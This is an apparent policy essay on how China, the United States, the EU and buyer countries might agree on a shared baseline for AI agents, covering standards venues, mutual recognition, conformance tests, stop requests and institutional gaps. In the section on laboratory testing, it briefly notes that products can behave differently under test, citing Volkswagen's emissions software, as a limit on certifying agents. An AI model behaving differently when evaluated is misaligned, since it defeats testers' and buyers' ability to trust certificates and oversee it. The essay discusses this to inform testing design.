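Before a software maker can drop a contact for ignoring complaints, somebody has to decide how contacts must answer them. China has invited other countries to write common rules for agents, the United States prefers to let companies write them, and the EU relies on its own law. All three could probably accept a few shared message formats and duties. A general agreement on what makes an agent safe is much less likely, partly because neither the United States nor China has an office that could both negotiate and enforce one.

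### China's July 2026 initiative

The Cyberspace Administration of China presented its Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The ten-point text, which Yicai published in Chinese, supports open, non-discriminatory international standards that all countries help write. It also supports mutual recognition of interfaces, protocols and the meanings of messages. Other points cover research on agent identity, shared infrastructure, safety throughout an agent's life, data transfers and help for developing countries. The initiative is not binding, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*.

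Chinese state media emphasised trust. Ou Zhonghong of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told CCTV News that trust is the security check at the door, because one malicious agent could pass false information to factories, hospitals and banks. CCTV also said the initiative includes principles of traceable behaviour and clear responsibility, but neither phrase appears in its ten points. Of the safety functions that two stacks would have to share, the initiative names only identity. Its general call for a safety framework might cover permission limits, logs, stop requests and incident reports, but someone would still have to write the standards for them.

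It is also unclear who supports the initiative. The regulator proposed it with unnamed "relevant parties", and Xinhua's summary mentions no foreign government.

The ninth point is that countries should respect each other's ways of governing and avoid imposing rules in one direction. An American official might read that as a defence of censorship, and a Malaysian official as protection from both superpowers.

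### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there. Xinhua reported in November that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify the agreement. Joining WAICO doesn't mean that these countries endorsed the initiative on agents.

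SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members of WAICO, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa. Neither the United States nor any EU country is on the list, though any state may join. A council will make WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat will carry them out.

It is not yet clear how much the organisation will do about standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards and ensuring interoperability among the organisation's main functions. But the three priorities SESEC describes are training and other capacity building, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN.

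SESEC calls it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Members could do so without a vote. If Chinese engineers trained a ministry's staff and supplied free software that followed GB/Z 185, the ministry would have little reason to look for another standard.

### American companies and European law

At a summit in India in February 2026, alongside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, US officials backed voluntary standards for agents, which companies would agree on with NIST's help, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Austin Marin, then acting head of CAISI, NIST's AI centre, said that brake lights are red because industry agreed on the colour, not because a government ordered it. Federal safety rules do require red brake lights, but those rules grew out of an industry standard,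 so the example is better evidence that voluntary standards can become law once everyone uses them.

The White House adviser Sihao Huang added a commercial argument. Huang said that several countries and companies had tried to build closed national networks, but only the open web reached the whole world, and it made Silicon Valley rich. The Trump administration hopes to repeat this with AI. Since July 2025 it has run a programme to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad. Those sales benefit from an open protocol and would suffer under one that required Chinese identity codes.

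The EU already has binding rules in the AI Act, and its standards bodies are now working out the technical details in "harmonised standards". A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers, while a company that doesn't must show compliance some other way. The standards are late, which was one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The EU would presumably welcome a baseline that worked alongside its law but resist one that weakened it. Because most purchasing agents are not high-risk, it could accept a common format for orders without changing the AI Act.

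### Countries that buy from both sides

Most governments will buy agents rather than build them, and many will buy from both China and the United States. Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement and hosts large data centres for American companies. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership at the July conference. Eight months earlier, Kazakhstan had announced a large deal for Nvidia chips. At the same conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

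Buyers have good reason to avoid depending on one supplier. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew the one it had just released to the public, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The government later lifted the restriction on that model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests the restrictions may have pushed other countries to look at Chinese open models, which the US government cannot switch off.

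These countries may need a baseline more than China or the United States does. Suppose a Malaysian port uses a Chinese agent to schedule its cranes and an American one to file customs forms. The port needs to be able to stop either agent and read both sets of logs, regardless of relations between Beijing and Washington. It could require these abilities in its purchase contracts now, and sellers that wanted the business would have to comply. If many buyers set the same requirements, they could create a baseline before China and the United States agreed on one.

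### Six possible venues

A baseline that suits engineers may not satisfy governments, and the bodies that write standards differ in whom they serve.

| Venue | Who takes part | Speed | Technical skill | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, including those of China, the United States and EU countries | Usually about three years | Broad, through national delegations | Voluntary, but trade rules encourage governments to use its standards |
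| ITU | 194 governments, plus companies and universities | Its agent group is only starting | Long experience with digital identity, less with agent software | Voluntary unless a country writes a standard into law |
| IETF | Individual engineers from any country | Often several years, though companies can use drafts sooner | Strongest on internet protocols | None, apart from demand for compatible products |
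| Network of AI institutes | Ten countries, without China | Quick for joint tests | Strongest on testing models | None |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, without the United States | Still choosing its leaders | Unproven, and most members have limited AI industries | Its announced work is cooperation, not regulation |
| Bilateral talks | China and the United States | Quick if both leaders push, otherwise slow | Depends on who attends | Only if the two sides sign something binding |

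In July, ITU (2026) announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and agents. The group plans to produce common definitions, designs for checking credentials across systems, and criteria for assessing agents. Its first two meetings were scheduled for Paris in November 2026 and Geneva in January 2027. It reports to the committee that writes ITU's security standards, so its documents will not be standards themselves.

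China might prefer the ITU, where governments are the main members, and the United States might prefer the IETF, where its companies are influential. The dispute over New IP would make many Western engineers wary of an ITU protocol for agents. But the two bodies have shared work before. The ITU published the certificate format X.509 in 1988, the IETF adapted it for the internet in the 1990s, and browser makers decided which certificates to accept. An agent baseline could develop the same way, with definitions from the ITU or ISO/IEC, message formats from the IETF, and enforcement by the companies that check credentials.

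The network of AI institutes would be a good place to compare tests, but it cannot set a baseline between rivals while one of them is outside it. WAICO has the same problem because the other rival is outside it. Bilateral talks suit official stop requests and warnings, such as those the new US-China incident channel may carry, but they are a poor place to write message formats. Two delegations could spend years on details that engineers would settle quickly, such as a date field, and other countries, such as Malaysia, would have no say.

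### One common standard

A single standard would be simplest for software to handle. The American supplier's ordering system could read every buyer's permission limits in one format, and a stop request would use the same format in Shanghai, Chicago and Berlin.

But a full standard covering identity, permissions, logs and tests would take years to write, and a flaw in it would affect every stack. China's experience with WAPI also shows how badly one side may react to a security standard it suspects the other controls.

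Governments that adopt the same standard may still not accept each other's certificates. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, and about 30 countries, including the United States, have agreed to recognise certificates issued under it up to a certain level. China has adopted the same text as a national standard but hasn't joined the agreement. A Chinese laboratory can therefore apply the same standard as an American one and produce a certificate that an American agency won't recognise.

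### Mutual recognition of different standards

Governments can recognise each other's safety rules or, less ambitiously, each other's test results. Under the first approach, the EU would accept that an agent meeting Chinese rules is safe enough for Europe. Under the second, it would accept a Chinese laboratory's results from testing the agent against European rules. Article 39 of the AI Act allows the second approach if the EU has an agreement with the other country and the laboratory meets equivalent requirements.

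Even allies find it difficult to accept each other's product tests and inspections. The United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered several kinds of product. It worked for telecommunications equipment, but the part on electrical safety broke down because the American workplace safety regulator would not accept European test bodies. The part on inspecting medicine factories took nearly 20 years to take full effect.

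The US is, by contrast, becoming less willing to accept Chinese testing. In May 2025 the US communications regulator, the FCC, voted to stop recognising laboratories controlled by the Chinese government, even for testing ordinary electronics. It estimated that laboratories in China tested about 75% of such products. The US is therefore unlikely to accept Chinese tests of AI agents that make purchases.

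The United States also has no compulsory test for agents that China could recognise, so China would be opening its market to agents whose makers follow a standard only by choice. Recognition therefore looks realistic only for something small, such as the short list of contacts who answer tracing requests.

### "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. Sheehan instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the two exchange some of what they learn. They might warn each other about new threats and share methods of testing models for dangerous abilities. Experts could discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings.

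Sheehan doesn't assume that either side will tell the truth. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a risk, the Americans can't simply trust them, but a detailed conversation often reveals whether the Chinese have thought seriously about the problem. Without any contact, each side would probably assume that the other was ignoring safety to win, and might then ignore it too.

MacCarthy and Schonander support this approach and offer a precedent. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader's policy depended on the other's, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the crisis mechanism and red lines that the analyst Paul Triolo had proposed were too ambitious. Two months later Trump and Xi agreed to an incident channel but announced no red lines, so part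 of Triolo's proposal was more realistic than it had seemed.

Parallel action suits the agent safety functions that either stack can handle alone, such as testing before release and resisting attacks. An American developer that learned how Chinese engineers detect planted instructions could use the method without any agreement.

It would help much less with the sensor order. Both countries might pass excellent domestic laws, and the Shanghai firm might limit its sub-agent to 200 and keep perfect logs while the supplier checks every order. The supplier's software still couldn't read the limit if the two sides had chosen different formats, and a stop request might reach nobody. Sheehan writes mainly about the most advanced models, where the largest dangers lie, and so does not need to solve this problem.

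The three strategies work best for different parts of the baseline. A common format is worth the effort for identifiers and stop requests. Mutual recognition could cover a short list of contacts, and parallel action could cover nearly everything else.

### What can a test show about an agent?

If China and the United States agreed on formats for identifiers, limits and stop requests, each would still want to know whether the other's companies followed them.

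A **conformance test** sends prepared messages to a product and checks its replies. A tester might send the American supplier's ordering system an order with an expired credential, one with a changed quantity, and one for 2,000 sensors when the limit is 200. The system should refuse all three. The tester could also send the Shanghai firm's software a stop request and measure how long it takes to pause the agent. Anyone can repeat these tests without seeing the product's code.

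But a purchasing agent can send a correctly formatted and signed order for the wrong goods. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues argue that an agent can learn from a standard description what a tool does and how to call it, but the description cannot guarantee that the call is authorised or safe in context.

At a **test event**, developers connect their products to each other's and see what fails. The IETF and W3C value such evidence, and makers of hospital software have held these events since the late 1990s. They find problems that separate tests miss, especially where two companies have interpreted the same sentence in a standard differently. If a quantity field allowed ordinary text, an American system would read "2,000" as two thousand, while a German one might read it as two because Germans use a comma as the decimal mark. Both products could still pass their own tests. A joint event would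 probably be the cheapest useful step Chinese and American developers could take together, though it would show only that the products worked on the day, with engineers standing by to fix them.

A **certificate from an accredited laboratory** adds an independent test. Accreditation bodies in China, the United States and Europe already recognise each other's judgement of which laboratories are competent, but regulators may still refuse the results, as the FCC did.

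Laboratories can test an agent's behaviour as well as its messages, but the numbers are discouraging. If an agent makes a serious mistake with probability p on each task, the chance that it passes n independent tests without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A laboratory that runs n tests without a mistake can be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 3/n. After 300 such tests, that limit is 1%, so an agent that places 10,000 orders a year could still get about 100 of them wrong. To support a limit of one mistake in 10,000 orders, the laboratory would need about 30,000 tests without a mistake.

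Even that assumes the tests resemble real work. Attackers look for cases the laboratory didn't test, and some products behave differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A certificate also goes out of date when the company changes the agent's model, which may happen every few months.

It would therefore be more useful to certify the ordinary software around the model, including the parts that check signatures, enforce spending limits and stop the agent on request. These parts change less often than the model and do roughly the same thing every time. The certificate should state exactly which controls the laboratory tested, because a buyer could easily take "certified agent" to mean that the agent makes good decisions.

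### Objections to a shared baseline

The regulator that proposed China's initiative also oversees the country's online censorship, and Sheehan notes that China's early AI rules were meant to protect existing controls on information. A shared rule against "harmful" agents could let Beijing ask American companies to stop an agent that collects news about protests. China, in turn, may fear that the baseline would become a way to enforce sanctions, as web certificates did against Russian companies.

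This is a good reason to keep opinions and content out of the baseline. A stop request should have to name an act from the agreed list, which would include acts such as spending money or deleting data but not publishing an article. As with tracing, this rule would not protect people from their own government.

Critics also fear that cooperation would **leak security knowledge**. Asia Society considers cyber operations especially sensitive because of Chinese attacks on American infrastructure and theft of intellectual property. Sheehan concedes that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it, but would still share a technique, even with an adversary, if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure either percentage that precisely, and officials will disagree about which techniques are safe to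 share.

The objection is much weaker against the baseline than against exchanges about advanced models. The formats for signatures and stop requests are public anyway, and attackers learn little from them. Warnings are more sensitive, so they should leave out the method of attack where possible.

**Large companies might benefit most.** The four American companies at the February summit all supported open standards, but they also have the staff to attend every meeting and shape the text. Chinese experts told CCTV News that a few technology giants already lock in users and developers. Certification tests could increase large companies' advantage. If certification costs $50,000 in each of three markets, the $150,000 total is 0.3% of sales for a company that sells $50 million of agents a year, and 30% for one that sells $500,000. Mutual recognition would reduce the small company's share to 10%,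 which is still a lot. It would help more to provide free test software and require laboratory tests only for agents that can do serious damage.

The baseline could also discourage companies and governments from going beyond it. Once a company is certified, its managers may see no reason to pay for more than the baseline requires, and a government may hesitate to ask for more in case it drives business away. In Europe, a company that meets a harmonised standard gets no extra legal presumption for exceeding it.

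Reviewing the baseline every two years or so would help keep it from becoming a ceiling, as would always letting hosts set stricter limits for their own systems, such as the supplier's approval step for large orders. Hosts can also use stricter limits as an excuse to keep out foreign rivals, so they should have to apply them to domestic agents too. Some risk would remain, but it is more serious where companies already do better than the baseline. Hardly any company can yet process a stop request from the other country, so even a modest requirement would raise the standard for nearly everyone.

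### Neither government has one responsible body

An American official who wanted to negotiate the baseline would first have to work out whom to bring. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that few people have both the expertise to evaluate advanced AI and the power to make decisions.

In the United States, CAISI knows the most about testing models, but it cannot license them or block a release. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. The Treasury secretary leads the talks with China but has a small staff with little background in AI. The National Security Agency has expertise and influence, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the opening talks. A June executive order created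 a voluntary, classified review of the most capable models before release, focused mostly on cyber attacks.

Responsibility in China is similarly scattered across the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency, the foreign ministry and the security services. Asia Society finds no body with clear power to evaluate the most advanced models. Three agencies issued the Opinions on agents, and a fourth ordered the mandatory security standard.

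The US and Chinese governments have already lost one channel this way. They held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not continue them after the change of US president. MacCarthy and Schonander say the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society says instead that both sides relied on generalists. On either account, nobody at the talks could both judge a technical proposal and carry it out at home.

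Asia Society expects the new dialogue to take at least one or two years to produce separate channels, with experts discussing evaluation and senior officials providing oversight. That estimate is for talks about the most advanced models. A small baseline for agents would be easier to set, because neither government would have to decide which models are safe to release. NIST and China's standards agency could support the message formats, and companies could begin using them without waiting for a treaty.

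Stop requests and warnings still need someone with the authority to act on them. If an American bank's contact in Shanghai does not answer at 3 am, a Chinese official must be able to call the operator and order a pause. In the United States, it isn't clear which official could do the same for a Chinese bank, or whether an American company would have to obey.
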